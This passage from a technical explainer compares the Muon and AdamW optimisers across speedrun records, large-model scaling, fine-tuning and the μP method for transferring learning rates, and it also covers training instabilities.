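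Jordan and colleagues say Muon improved the record by a factor of 1.35, but the list of records gives slightly different numbers. Training took 31.4 minutes with tuned AdamW, 24.9 with the first version of Muon and 22.3 with an improved version, which are speedups of 1.26 and 1.41 over AdamW. A week later, dividing Muon's arithmetic among the eight GPUs, instead of repeating it on each one, helped cut the time from 15.2 to 13.1 minutes. According to the repository, Muon's overhead is below 2% with this change, and Muon needs about a third less data than Adam.

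Muon also trained faster than AdamW at the larger scale of 1.5 billion parameters. PyTorch reports that Muon matched the performance of the largest GPT-2 in 10 hours on eight H100s, about 25% less time than the 13.3 hours AdamW took.

### Why Jordan trusts speedruns more than papers

Jordan argues that papers on new optimisers are unreliable because researchers rarely tune AdamW well enough. As evidence, he points to the many optimisers that were reported to beat AdamW by a wide margin but that nobody adopted, even though the industry spends billions on training and would like to spend less. His argument matches what Choi's and Nado's groups found when they retuned older optimisers.

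In a contest, the baseline is the previous record, and its holder wanted it to be fast. If a new method wins only because the baseline was badly tuned, somebody else can take the record by tuning the old method properly. Muon is a good test of this because each of its steps is slower than AdamW's. If a model trained with AdamW could learn as much from the same text, anyone could set a record by switching back. When Jordan made this argument, seven different people had set twelve further records, all still using Muon. A modified form called NorMuon was still in use after the 41st record in October 2025.

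The argument is good but weaker for the later records than for the first ones. After October 2024, entrants repeatedly changed the network while training it with Muon, and kept whatever worked. They would have discarded a change that helped only with AdamW. Switching back to AdamW would therefore mean retuning much of the recipe, and a failed attempt would be little evidence of how AdamW performs on a network chosen for it.

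*modded-nanoGPT-remixed* (Srivastava, 2025) tried to separate the two by tuning a fairly standard modern transformer, without the speedrun's more exotic parts, for both optimisers. It reached the target in 10 minutes 15 seconds with Adam and 6 minutes 7 seconds with Muon, a speedup of 1.68. The two versions still differ slightly, because the Adam version shares its weights between the embedding and the last layer, and the Muon version limits the size of its output scores. But an undertuned baseline is unlikely to explain such a large gap, since this Adam run is three times as fast as the best Adam record in the contest. That threefold improvement also shows that much of the speedrun's progress has nothing to do with Muon.

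A more serious objection is that the runs are short. By October 2025 the record run took 2 minutes 21 seconds and used only 0.73 billion tokens, about six per parameter. A post on Backlist (2026), a site that collects links, puts the record at 77 seconds in June 2026. Runs this short would not show problems that build up slowly. For example, the original Muon had no weight decay, and the main speedrun did well without it, but adding it in a longer version of the contest, with a 350-million-parameter model, cut the time from 29.3 to 28.1 minutes.

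Records 22 to 25, which changed only software, were exempt from repeated testing, and later runs showed that at least two of them, and probably all four, had an average loss of 3.281. Jordan let them stand because he thought his own mistake had caused this. The repository now also has a track that addresses the coupled changes. According to Prime Intellect, which builds tools for training AI, entrants compete to use the fewest steps and may change only the optimiser, the schedules, the initial weights and some other settings. However, counting steps removes the built-in penalty for slow optimisers on which Jordan's argument relies.

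### What Moonshot had to add

Jordan didn't know whether Muon would work for models with over 20 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, or whether its iterations could be spread over a large cluster. Moonshot took up these questions in February 2025 in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*. Liu, Su and colleagues found that the original version lost its advantage on larger models and longer runs, and they made three changes.

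When Muon was used without weight decay, some weights and layer outputs grew until the 16-bit format could no longer represent them accurately. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, about five times the compute-optimal amount. Plain Muon was ahead early on, but Muon with AdamW-style weight decay finished with a lower loss than both plain Muon and AdamW.

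**Matched update sizes.** Adam moves every weight by a similar amount, but the size of Muon's step depends on the shape of the matrix. An $A\times B$ matrix has $\min(A,B)$ singular values. If they are all 1, the squares of its entries add up to $\min(A,B)$. There are $AB$ entries, so their typical size (the root of the mean square) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\min(A,B)}{AB}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\max(A,B)}}$$

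A matrix of 2,048 by 8,192 therefore gets steps half as large as one of 2,048 by 2,048. Liu and colleagues multiply each step by $0.2\sqrt{\max(A,B)}$, which makes the typical size 0.2 for every shape. AdamW's steps are usually between 0.2 and 0.4 on the same scale, before the learning rate. So Muon can take over the learning rate and weight decay that people have tuned for AdamW:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\left(0.2\sqrt{\max(A,B)}\;X + \lambda W\right)$$

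On an 800-million-parameter model with wide feed-forward layers, scaling updates to correct for matrix shape lowered the validation loss from 2.812 to 2.789 early in training. PyTorch's version of Muon now includes this scaling as an option, but Jordan's original is the default.

**Distributed code.** Large training runs split the optimiser's stored numbers among many GPUs. This is easy with AdamW, which treats each weight separately, but the Newton-Schulz iteration needs the whole matrix. In Moonshot's version, each GPU collects the missing pieces of the matrices it partly holds, runs the iteration, and keeps only the part of the result it needs. This adds at most 25% to the communication. Muon also stores one running average per weight, while AdamW stores two. Liu and colleagues say the optimiser usually takes 1% to 3% of the time needed to compute the gradient, and that they noticed no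 delay compared with AdamW.

They then compared the two optimisers on five models, from 399 million parameters and 9 billion tokens to 1.5 billion parameters and 39 billion tokens. They searched for AdamW's best settings at each size and gave Muon the same ones, which if anything favours AdamW. Then they fitted a curve through each optimiser's losses, with $C$ for the training computation:

$$\text{Muon: } 2.506\,C^{-0.052} \qquad \text{AdamW: } 2.608\,C^{-0.054}$$

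"Muon is Scalable for LLM Training" estimates that Muon needs about 52% of AdamW's computation to reach the same loss, a 1.9x speedup and much larger than the one on CIFAR-10. In the paper's fit, AdamW's loss falls slightly faster as computation increases, which implies that Muon saves less at larger sizes. Later studies disagree about how fast the saving shrinks.

Finally, they trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. They also trained an AdamW twin with the same settings, and compared the two after 1.2 trillion tokens:

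| Benchmark | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 60.2 | 60.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 45.3 | 43.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 43.8 | 45.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 16.1 | 19.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 29.3 | 37.2 |
| MBPP (programming) | 36.8* | 52.9 |

The starred score belongs to a model of the same design that DeepSeek trained with AdamW on 1.33 trillion tokens. Moonlight's AdamW counterpart scored 49.2 on MBPP, 3.7 points less than the Muon version. The two companies' AdamW models differ by more than 12 points, so data and other settings evidently matter more than the optimiser at this level.

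Muon scored higher on ten of the eleven benchmarks in the full comparison, mostly by small margins. The largest gain, eight points on HumanEval, is less impressive than it looks because it amounts to only 13 of the test's 164 problems. The gain on MATH is more reliable because its usual test set is thirty times as large. These results come from one run per optimiser, compared before either had fully lowered its learning rate.

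### Trillion-parameter models

Moonshot ran into another problem with Muon while developing Kimi K2, the trillion-parameter model it released in July 2025. In a mid-sized test run, attention scores climbed past 1,000, and scores that large can make training unstable. The score between two positions is the product of a "query" and a "key", which the network computes with separate weight matrices. If both matrices grow, the score grows with their product.

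Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, rescales weights after each optimiser step. Each attention layer has many "heads", which compute their own scores. If the largest score $S$ in a head exceeds 100, QK-Clip multiplies that head's query and key weights by $\sqrt{100/S}$ each. For example, if $S$ is 400, it halves both sets of weights, which brings the score down to 100. Moonshot reports that Kimi K2 trained this way on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The problem could not have appeared in a CIFAR-10 network, which has no attention.

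Other developers have since adopted Muon. Z.ai, another Chinese company, reports using it to train GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model from February 2026. Z.ai applies the iteration to each attention head's weights separately and says that this kept the scores stable without clipping. Vlado Boza had earlier found something similar at small scale in the NanoGPT speedrun, where Muon worked better on the query, key and value matrices separately than on all three joined together. DeepSeek also reports training most of V4's weights with Muon.

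These reports show that Muon works at production scale. They don't measure its speedup at that scale, because that would require training a second trillion-parameter model with a different optimiser.

Muon's success also doesn't mean that speedrun winners usually scale. People know its history because it worked, and it was one of dozens of changes behind the NanoGPT records. Jordan says in the *Modded-NanoGPT* repository that some of the others, such as the limit on output scores, probably won't scale. Estimating how often winning changes carry over would require testing all of them on large models, including those that look unpromising.

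### Time lost to overhead

Muon can reduce the number of training steps needed without reducing training time. In *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion transformers with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters on 256 H100s. These models generate images by starting with random noise and gradually removing it. After the same number of steps, the models trained with Muon had a lower loss at every size, and their images were statistically closer to real ones, by 13% to 19% on the main measure.

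But Muon's computations took up 41% to 45% of the time for each step. On the smallest model, a step took 1.87 times as long as with AdamW, so Muon would have to reach a target in 53% as many steps as AdamW to take the same total time. At all four sizes, AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time. Muon was still the better choice for reaching the lowest final loss, so here too the speedup depends on the target.

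Moonshot's figure of 1% to 3% is far lower because the two groups divided the work differently. Chenghao Li's group spread the rows of every matrix over all GPUs, so every GPU had to collect every matrix and repeat the same iteration. $B$ in the formula $5m/B$ is then one GPU's share of the batch, which was 16 pictures out of 4,096. In Moonshot's version, each GPU handles only the matrices in its own share of the weights. Even with a better division, GPUs may have to wait for communication, and matrices of different sizes make it impossible to share the work perfectly evenly, as NVIDIA notes about its own code for such optimisers.

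Chenghao Li and colleagues made Muon faster by running the full iteration only on every third step. On the other two, they scale each row of the momentum matrix to the same length, which needs little communication. This cut the time per step by 16% to 24% and kept image quality about the same. The full iteration is still necessary on some steps. On the smallest model, scaling rows at every step gave a score of 51.3 on the main measure (lower is better), against 41.7 for ordinary Muon and 41.9 for the mixture. The mixture still took 42% longer per step than AdamW.

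A much smaller comparison found that even the winner can depend on whether one counts data or time. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, trained two language models (18 and 34 million parameters) and a small vision transformer on two versions of CIFAR-100, one balanced and one with very unequal classes. Each optimiser got 23 candidate settings per task, and then five runs with the same seeds as the other. The next table shows how much lower Muon's validation loss was, averaged over the whole run. A minus sign means that AdamW's was lower:

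| Task | Muon's gain at equal data | Muon's gain at equal time | Share of training time spent in Muon's step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, 18 million parameters | 3.3% | −7.0% | 63% |
| Language, 34 million parameters | 4.5% | −3.4% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100, balanced | 17.0% | 19.7% | 70% |
| CIFAR-100, unequal classes | 22.4% | 22.3% | 63% |

(The percentages for time and data are not directly comparable on the image tasks, because each compares the two optimisers over a different stretch of training.)

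With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. With equal training time, it did better on images but worse on text, so its large time savings on CIFAR-100 did not carry over to language models.

The loss is probably weak evidence about large models, however. The language runs used only 4,096 tokens per step. By the formula, Muon's arithmetic should be at most 31% of the gradient's on the smaller model and 47% on the larger, or 24% and 32% of the total. The measured shares are far higher, and the larger model's share is the lower of the two. This suggests that most of the time went into starting many tiny operations that left the GPU partly idle, although Akhtar and colleagues didn't measure this separately. They warn against applying their timings to larger models or better code.

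Their result on tuning raises a more general concern. With only one randomly chosen setting, the loss averaged over the run was, on average, 13.7% above the best candidate's for Muon and 7.5% for AdamW. With ten settings to choose from, both figures fell below 1%. These figures depend on the range of settings available to each optimiser, but they are consistent with AlgoPerf's second round, where Muon's performance fell more than AdamW's when all tasks had to share one setting.

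### Fine-tuning after long pretraining

After a language model's main training, called pretraining, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. When Liu and colleagues at Moonshot fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a public model from Alibaba, Muon scored lower than Adam on all four benchmarks, for example 85.8 against 89.8 on GSM8K. They concluded that Muon is more useful in pretraining than in fine-tuning, and that switching optimisers between the two stages can reduce performance somewhat.

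Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, tested whether pretraining with Muon or AdamW gives a better starting point for fine-tuning. They pretrained models of 30 to 600 million parameters on up to 154 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on four datasets, in nearly 600 pretraining and 29,000 fine-tuning runs. Fine-tuning makes a model better at the new task but worse at predicting ordinary text, which researchers call forgetting. A higher learning rate increases both effects, so the team varied it widely and compared the best trade-offs that each pretrained model could reach.

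After short pretraining, Muon's models learned more and forgot less than AdamW's, but after long pretraining the reverse was true, even though Muon had the lower pretraining loss at every length. On a dataset of mathematical questions, the switch came at 320 tokens per parameter (about 10 billion tokens) for the 30-million-parameter model and at 10 tokens per parameter (about 6 billion tokens) for the 600-million-parameter model. The exact point varied between datasets, but it always came earlier for larger models. For comparison, the usual rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computation is about 20 tokens per parameter.

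To explain this, they look at the scores that a model gives to the possible next tokens, before it turns them into probabilities:

$$\text{margin-to-spread ratio} = \frac{\text{score of the right token} - \text{average score of the wrong ones}}{\text{standard deviation of the wrong ones}}$$

Suppose one model scores the right token 8 points above the average wrong one, and the wrong tokens' scores have a standard deviation of 2, so the ratio of lead to standard deviation is 4. Another model has a lead of 12 points but a standard deviation of 4, so its ratio is 3. The second model has the bigger lead, but some wrong tokens are probably closer to the right one, and a disturbance of the same relative size, such as fine-tuning, is more likely to push one of them ahead.

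In the trained language models, Muon had the higher ratio after short pretraining and AdamW after long pretraining, which matches the fine-tuning results. Catherine Li's group also proved a version of this for a single matrix that stores pairs of vectors as "facts". After one step from zero, the ratio under gradient descent, divided by the ratio under Muon, rises with the number of facts per dimension and approaches $3\pi/8 \approx 1.18$. The proof is suggestive, but it covers only one step and compares Muon with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW.

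If the trend continued to production models, it would be a real problem for Muon. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, or nearly 700 per active parameter, and either number is past the switch for the 600-million model. But Moonlight is evidence against so simple an extrapolation. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it after 1.2 trillion tokens, or about 80 per parameter, the version trained with Muon throughout beat the version trained with AdamW throughout on all four benchmarks:

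| Benchmark after fine-tuning | AdamW in both stages | Muon, then AdamW | Muon in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.0 | 50.2 | 55.7 |
| HumanEval | 53.1 | 52.4 | 57.3 |
| MBPP | 55.2 | 55.2 | 55.6 |
| GSM8K | 64.6 | 64.9 | 68.0 |

In this table, models pretrained with Muon show no clear benefit from it when fine-tuned with AdamW, which is how many users of public models would fine-tune them. Moonshot also used the same starting learning rate for every combination and didn't measure forgetting on ordinary text, so the two studies don't test quite the same thing. Moonlight and its AdamW counterpart would be good models for repeating Catherine Li's comparison because they are over twenty times as large as her largest models.

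## Setting a large model's learning rate by tuning a small one

Moonshot used Muon with learning rates that people had already tuned for AdamW. Finding such a rate by trial and error takes little compute on CIFAR-10, but trying seven rates on a production model would mean training it seven times. Developers therefore tune hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training) on a small model and use them for the large one, which is called hyperparameter transfer. Copying the learning rate unchanged often fails if the large network is much wider, meaning that its layers output longer lists of numbers.

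### One step through a wide layer

A layer inside the network has $n$ inputs $x_j$ and $n$ outputs $y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}x_j$. The inputs have a typical size of 1, and the starting weights are random with a typical size of $1/\sqrt n$. Each output is then a sum of $n$ random terms that mostly cancel, so its typical size is about 1 for any width $n$.

Now train on one example with Adam. The gradient for the weight $W_{ij}$ is $\delta_i x_j$, where $\delta_i$ is the rate at which the loss changes with $y_i$. Adam's first step ignores the size of the gradient and moves each weight by $\eta$ against its sign. When the same example comes through again, the output has changed by

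$$\Delta y_i = \sum_j \Delta W_{ij}\,x_j = -\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\delta_i)\sum_{j}\lvert x_j\rvert \approx -0.8\,\eta\, n\,\mathrm{sign}(\delta_i)$$

(The average absolute value of a standard normal number is about 0.8.) This time nothing cancels, because every weight moved so as to push the output the same way. The change in the output is therefore proportional to $n$, even though the starting output doesn't depend on $n$.

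With a learning rate of 0.001 and a width of 256, each output moves by about 0.2. At a width of 4,096, it moves by 3.3, several times its original size, and training may well diverge. Bringing the change back to 0.2 requires dividing the learning rate by 4,096/256 = 16, which gives 0.0000625. Real batches contain many examples, but the weight changes still align with typical inputs, so the learning rate for such a layer should be proportional to $1/n$.

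Lowering the rate for the whole network would make the embedding learn too slowly. The network looks up a token's numbers in the embedding without summing over the width, and Adam moves each number by about $\eta$ per step at any width. With a sixteenth of the learning rate, the embedding would learn sixteen times more slowly. The best single rate is therefore a compromise, and the compromise gets worse as the network gets wider.

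The maximal update parametrisation, or μP, avoids the compromise by giving each kind of layer its own rule. Greg Yang and Edward Hu had introduced it for SGD, and Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, extended it to Adam. Going from width 256 to 4,096, it makes these changes:

| Weights | Typical size at the start | Adam's learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding and biases | unchanged | unchanged |
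| Matrices inside the network | divided by 4 | divided by 16 |
| Last layer | divided by 16 | divided by 16 |

Standard practice divides the starting weights by 4 in both of the last two rows and leaves all the learning rates unchanged. μP also changes attention, dividing the product of a query and a key, each a list of $d$ numbers, by $d$ instead of the usual $\sqrt d$. Dividing by $\sqrt d$ is right when the two lists are unrelated, but training makes them related, and their product then grows in proportion to $d$.

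With SGD, by contrast, the learning rate of the inner matrices stays the same as the network widens, because their gradients already shrink with width. Only the first and last layers and the biases need new rates.

### From ResNets to GPT-3

Yang and colleagues first showed the problem on CIFAR-10, using a simple fully connected network trained with SGD. As width grew from 256 to 8,192, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten. With μP, the rate that was best at width 128 was still best at 8,192.

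On ResNets, μP gave a small but useful gain of about 0.4 points. Tensor Programs V tuned David Page's fast ResNet for CIFAR-10 at half its normal width and reused the settings on a version 16 times as wide. Averaged over 15 seeds, accuracy was 95.29% with μP and 94.86% without. For ImageNet, the paper tried 64 settings on a ResNet with an eighth of the normal width. The full-width network then reached 77.16% with μP and 76.75% without. These results alone gave no sign that transferring settings without μP could be dangerous.

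On transformers, copying settings without μP made training diverge, both when moving to a translation model four times as wide and when moving from a 13-million-parameter model to BERT-large, which has 350 million. With μP, BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683, against 1.731 with its published settings. The whole search of 256 settings took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. The contrast with the ResNets probably comes partly from the optimiser, since μP changes less for SGD, and partly from batch normalisation, which resets the size of each layer's outputs.

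The largest test was a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. They narrowed it from 4,096 to 256, which left 40 million parameters, and trained this small model 467 times with random settings, 350 times on 4 billion tokens and 117 times on 16 billion. The large model trained on 300 billion tokens. Computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the search cost

$$\frac{40\times10^{6}\,\times\,(350\times4 + 117\times16)\times10^{9}}{6.7\times10^{9}\,\times\,300\times10^{9}} \approx 0.07$$

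or 7% of the final run. The resulting model had a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a new run with GPT-3's original settings, and did about as well on most tests as the published GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters.

It is unclear how much of this gain came from μP, because the two runs differed in other ways. The group discovered afterwards that the baseline run encoded token positions in an older way. The μP model also kept diverging in 16-bit arithmetic, so they trained it in 32-bit, and it used a different learning rate schedule. The experiment is still good evidence that settings from a model 168 times smaller can work well.

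### What μP leaves out

The theory behind μP covers only width, but Yang and colleagues found that settings also carried over roughly to deeper transformers, larger batches, longer passages and longer training. This held provided the small model and its training run weren't too small (they suggest at least 5,000 steps, for example). The best starting size of the weights did not carry over well to deeper models. They also don't expect weight decay or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, to transfer. These settings are mainly meant to prevent memorisation, and how much a model needs them depends on the amount of data, which μP doesn't account for. A new dataset or task may also need new tuning.

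Later work found that several of the approximate transfers need corrections. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) reports that settings must be rescaled for a different batch size, and adds rules for depth, batch size and the number of tokens. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) extends the approach to scaling width and depth together, including for the Muon and Shampoo optimizers.

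Training length matters most for the GPT-3 experiment. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) confirmed that μP keeps the best learning rate fixed across widths, but found that longer runs need a lower rate. It fitted a cube-root rule, under which a run eight times as long needs half the rate. If this rule held for GPT-3, the best rate for 16 billion tokens would have been about 2.7 times too high for 300 billion. Yang's group found that runs on 4 and 16 billion tokens gave similar results, but the rule predicts that the best rate differs by a factor of only 1.6 between those lengths, which is easy to miss in a random search over a thousandfold range of learning rates.

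### Why the best rate settles before the loss does

It is odd that a learning rate tuned on a small network works for a large one. The large network is worth training only because it behaves differently, yet if it behaved very differently, the small network's best learning rate should be useless for it. In *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) looked for something in training that determines the best learning rate and levels off early as width increases.

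They first worked out when transfer is worth doing. Suppose that as a network's width $n$ grows, the gap between its best loss and that of an infinitely wide network shrinks as $n^{-\alpha}$, and the gap between their best learning rates shrinks as $n^{-\beta}$. Near the optimum, missing the best rate by a small amount $b$ raises the loss roughly in proportion to $b^2$. For a fixed amount of computation, tuning a narrow network then beats tuning the wide one directly if and only if $\beta > \alpha/2$.

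μP doesn't guarantee this. They trained a two-layer network to tell whether a point lies inside a ball in 64 dimensions, a task that needs a very wide network. The best learning rate kept drifting as the width grew, and transfer offered no clear advantage over direct tuning.

On a small Llama-style transformer trained with Adam on Wikipedia text, the learning rate tuned at width 128 was still essentially the best at width 2,048. To find out why, the researchers split the loss reduction in every step among directions in each layer's weights and ranked the directions by their contribution. The top 60 produced most of the total reduction, and their contribution was almost the same at every width. The remaining directions explained why wider models did better, but their contribution depended much less on the learning rate. A narrow model therefore captures the large part of learning that is shared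 across widths, and that part mostly determines the best learning rate.

The CIFAR-10 experiment used a two-layer network and SGD with momentum. It had the same general structure, but transfer was "reliable but imperfect". Extra width also helped less, with the loss gap shrinking as about $n^{-0.77}$, compared with $n^{-0.52}$ for the transformer. By the paper's criterion, the error in the learning rate would have to fall to about a third for transfer to be worthwhile in a network 16 times as wide, compared with a half for the transformer.

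The network learned simple pictures, such as plain shots of aeroplanes, almost entirely through the top directions. For the easiest quarter of the pictures, the best learning rate was the same at all widths. For the hardest 5%, it fell as the network got wider, so a rate tuned on a narrow network was too high for these pictures on a wider one. This would matter to anyone who cares mostly about hard cases, such as a developer who tunes on average loss but wants to improve difficult reasoning.

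The comparison between CIFAR-10 and text changes the data, the network and the optimiser at once, so it doesn't show which one makes transfer less exact. Changing the optimiser alone can have a larger effect. When Ghosh and colleagues trained the same transformer with Muon, only about ten directions behaved alike across widths, and the best learning rate changed more than it did with Adam.

### A rule fitted on CIFAR-10, and a defeat at 12 billion parameters

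*Weight Scale Rebalancing* (Hou, Graham and Yurtsever, 2026) came close to directly testing whether CIFAR-10 can be used to set the learning rate of a language model, with transformers for both tasks. Many matrices in a transformer work in pairs, such as the query and key matrices, and doubling the first while halving the second leaves the pair's output unchanged. The rescaled pair still trains differently, because a step of the same size is relatively smaller for the doubled matrix. After every step, Hou and colleagues rescale both matrices to a fixed size and store the removed scale in a separate set of numbers between them.

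The learning rate for these matrices then depends only on their shape, apart from one constant. They chose the constant from five candidates on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using vision transformers with 1.2 to 9.5 million parameters. This gives a rate of 0.000217 for attention and twice that for standard feed-forward layers, at any width. Without further tuning, the method did about as well as ordinary training with a learning rate and weight decay tuned separately for each model, both on ImageNet and on language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

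Of the published results on learning rates, this is the most encouraging for small image experiments. It suggests that the type of network matters more here than the type of data. But the rule works only with the rescaling, and the ImageNet results come from single runs.

μP has had mixed results in recent tests. It did well in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), on language models that combine attention with state-space layers, which carry a running summary of the text. In standard networks, the best rate fell threefold as the width grew, and reusing the small model's rate raised the loss by 1.1% to 8.7%. With μP, the reused rate gave a slightly lower loss than a standard network achieved after retuning.

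The largest test went against it. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared μP with a simpler approach, which is to find the best single learning rate for several model sizes and fit a formula. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 0.55 to 3 billion parameters on about 120 billion tokens each, and obtained

$$\eta_{\text{best}} \propto N^{-0.22}\,D^{-0.35}$$

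for $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens. Doubling the data lowers the best rate by 22%, close to the 21% of the cube-root rule. For μP, they tuned a 2-billion-parameter model and added recent corrections for depth, weight decay and training length. They then trained models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens using each approach. At both sizes, the model with the fitted rate scored higher on general-knowledge tests in English and Chinese for most of training and at the end.

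They also tested μP's central idea that different layers need different learning rates. Tuning the rates separately for the embedding, the last layer, the inner matrices and the part that selects experts brought no real gain. The loss curves of two 4-billion-parameter models, one with separate rates and one with a single rate, were almost identical.

Ludziejewski, Małaśnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupled Relative Learning Rate Schedules*, had instead reported a gain on smaller models. They tuned separate schedules for each part of a 34-million-parameter transformer and reused the ratios on larger ones, retuning only the overall rate. This reduced the number of training steps needed, with a speedup of 1.17 times at 34 million parameters, 1.19 at 113 million and 1.09 at 906 million. If the speedup keeps shrinking in larger models, that would fit Zhou's finding of no gain at 4 billion,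 although the two groups used different networks and schedules.

Zhou's comparison is a reason not to treat μP as a guarantee, but it doesn't refute the derivation. It tests one implementation with many added corrections, and the fitted formula had the advantage of data from four model sizes. If Zhou and colleagues ran all seven candidate rates in full at each size, fitting the formula also took nearly as much computation as the 12-billion-parameter run itself, whereas the search for GPT-3 took 7% as much as its full run.

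### Making small models fail like large ones

The $1/n$ rule can also be used in reverse, to translate a large model's settings to a small one. A step of the same size has a larger effect in a wider layer, so raising the learning rate in a narrow network can imitate a wide one. When a transformer of width 8,192 diverged in the middle of training, Yang and colleagues translated its settings to width 256, and the small model diverged too. They quickly saw that the small model's attention scores had grown far too large, and later confirmed the same cause in the large model.

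Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) made this systematic in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*. They trained language models of many sizes with seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 and measured "learning rate sensitivity", the average gap between the final loss at each rate and the best final loss. If a run diverges, they use its starting loss as its final loss. For example, if six rates gave a loss of 3.0 and the seventh diverged from a starting loss of 10.4, the sensitivity would be (10.4 − 3.0)/7, or about 1.06.

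Two problems seen in large models also appeared in small ones at high learning rates. The first was growing attention scores, seen earlier in a 22-billion-parameter vision transformer and later in Kimi K2. Normalising the queries and keys before multiplying them had fixed the problem in the vision transformer, and it also worked in the small models. With this change, even a 1.2-billion-parameter model could train at a learning rate of 0.3.

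The second fault is that the scores $y_i$ a model gives to the possible next tokens can all drift together. The model turns these scores into probabilities $e^{y_i}/Z$, where $Z=\sum_j e^{y_j}$. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss doesn't stop the drift. In a model with only 2.4 million parameters, the scores became very negative towards the end of training. Adding a small penalty of $0.0001\,(\log Z)^2$ to the loss, another remedy from large models, prevented this.

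Wortsman and colleagues also tried to predict a fault in advance, which is harder than reproducing a known one. They recorded the largest attention score after 2,000 steps and found that every run with a score above 10,000 had diverged. Before training a model with 4.8 billion parameters, they extended the trend over model sizes to make a single prediction, that its score would exceed 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.01 if they left out the normalisation. When they trained the model, it diverged, and its largest score was close to the predicted one.

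They also found a problem that few people had documented. Gradients shrink as models and learning rates grow, and in the largest model they approached Adam's default $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, the small constant in the denominator of its step. A weight with a steady gradient of $10^{-8}$ moves by half the intended amount, since $10^{-8}/(10^{-8}+10^{-8}) = 0.5$. In the 4.8-billion-parameter model, at a learning rate of 0.3, lowering $\epsilon$ to $10^{-15}$ improved the loss, while raising it to $10^{-6}$ made training diverge. Even the default $\epsilon$ can therefore be too big for a large transformer, although Choi's group had found a huge $\epsilon$ convenient for turning Adam into SGD on images.

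μP kept the best learning rate steady in these experiments, but it neither lowered the loss nor widened the range of rates that worked. Models with μP still needed the normalisation of queries and keys at high rates.

### Faults that the small runs miss

*An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) repeated the test of attention scores on models with 540 million parameters. Runs with high learning rates again began to diverge once the largest score passed a threshold, here 4,000 after 1,000 steps. Corrupted training text can also make models diverge. Even with so much noise that every run failed, the scores never reached 4,000, so a low score doesn't mean that a run is safe.

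Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence in dense models, which have no mixture-of-experts layers. They did not study sudden loss spikes, such as those DeepSeek traced to such layers in V4.

Short runs can end before a slow instability appears. Wortsman and colleagues found that halving or doubling the number of steps made little difference to learning rate sensitivity, but their standard run covered only 13 billion tokens. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) used the same length to compare remedies for drifting token scores. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) trained models with 404 million parameters on 96 billion tokens, about 240 per parameter. Runs with different learning rates looked similar for much of training. Then, at the higher rates, the token scores grew rapidly, and in several runs the loss got worse. Shorter runs ended before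 this happened, so a developer who tuned on them could have chosen a learning rate that fails only late in the full run.

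## Whether the speedup over AdamW shrinks as models grow

A large model can train well with a learning rate that is only close to the best one. Comparing two optimisers takes more care, because a small error in either one's settings can affect the result as much as the choice of optimiser. Estimates of Muon's speedup over AdamW therefore vary widely. Moonshot's was 1.9x, and later studies of language models of similar size found speedups from 1.1x to 1.55x. Results also differ on whether the speedup shrinks as models grow, which matters more to anyone training a model far larger than those tested.

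### How a small gap in loss becomes a large speedup

Over a limited range, a language model's loss $L$ roughly follows a power law in the training computation $C$:

$$L = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

For language models $\alpha$ is around 0.05, so ten times the computation lowers the loss by only about 11%. Suppose two optimisers have the same $\alpha$ but different values of $A$. Setting their losses equal gives

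$$\text{speedup} = \frac{C_{\text{AdamW}}}{C_{\text{new}}} = \left(\frac{A_{\text{AdamW}}}{A_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

The computation has dropped out of the right-hand side, so the speedup is the same at every scale. But $1/\alpha$ is 20, and raising a ratio to the 20th power turns tiny differences into large ones:

| New optimiser's loss at equal computation | Speedup |
|---|---|
| 0.5% lower | 1.11 |
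| 1% lower | 1.22 |
| 1.7% lower | 1.41 |
| 3.4% lower | 2.00 |

A speedup of 1.4 over AdamW gives a loss only 1.2% lower than a speedup of 1.1 does, a difference of less than 0.04 for a model with a loss of 3. A slightly wrong learning rate can easily raise the loss by that much.

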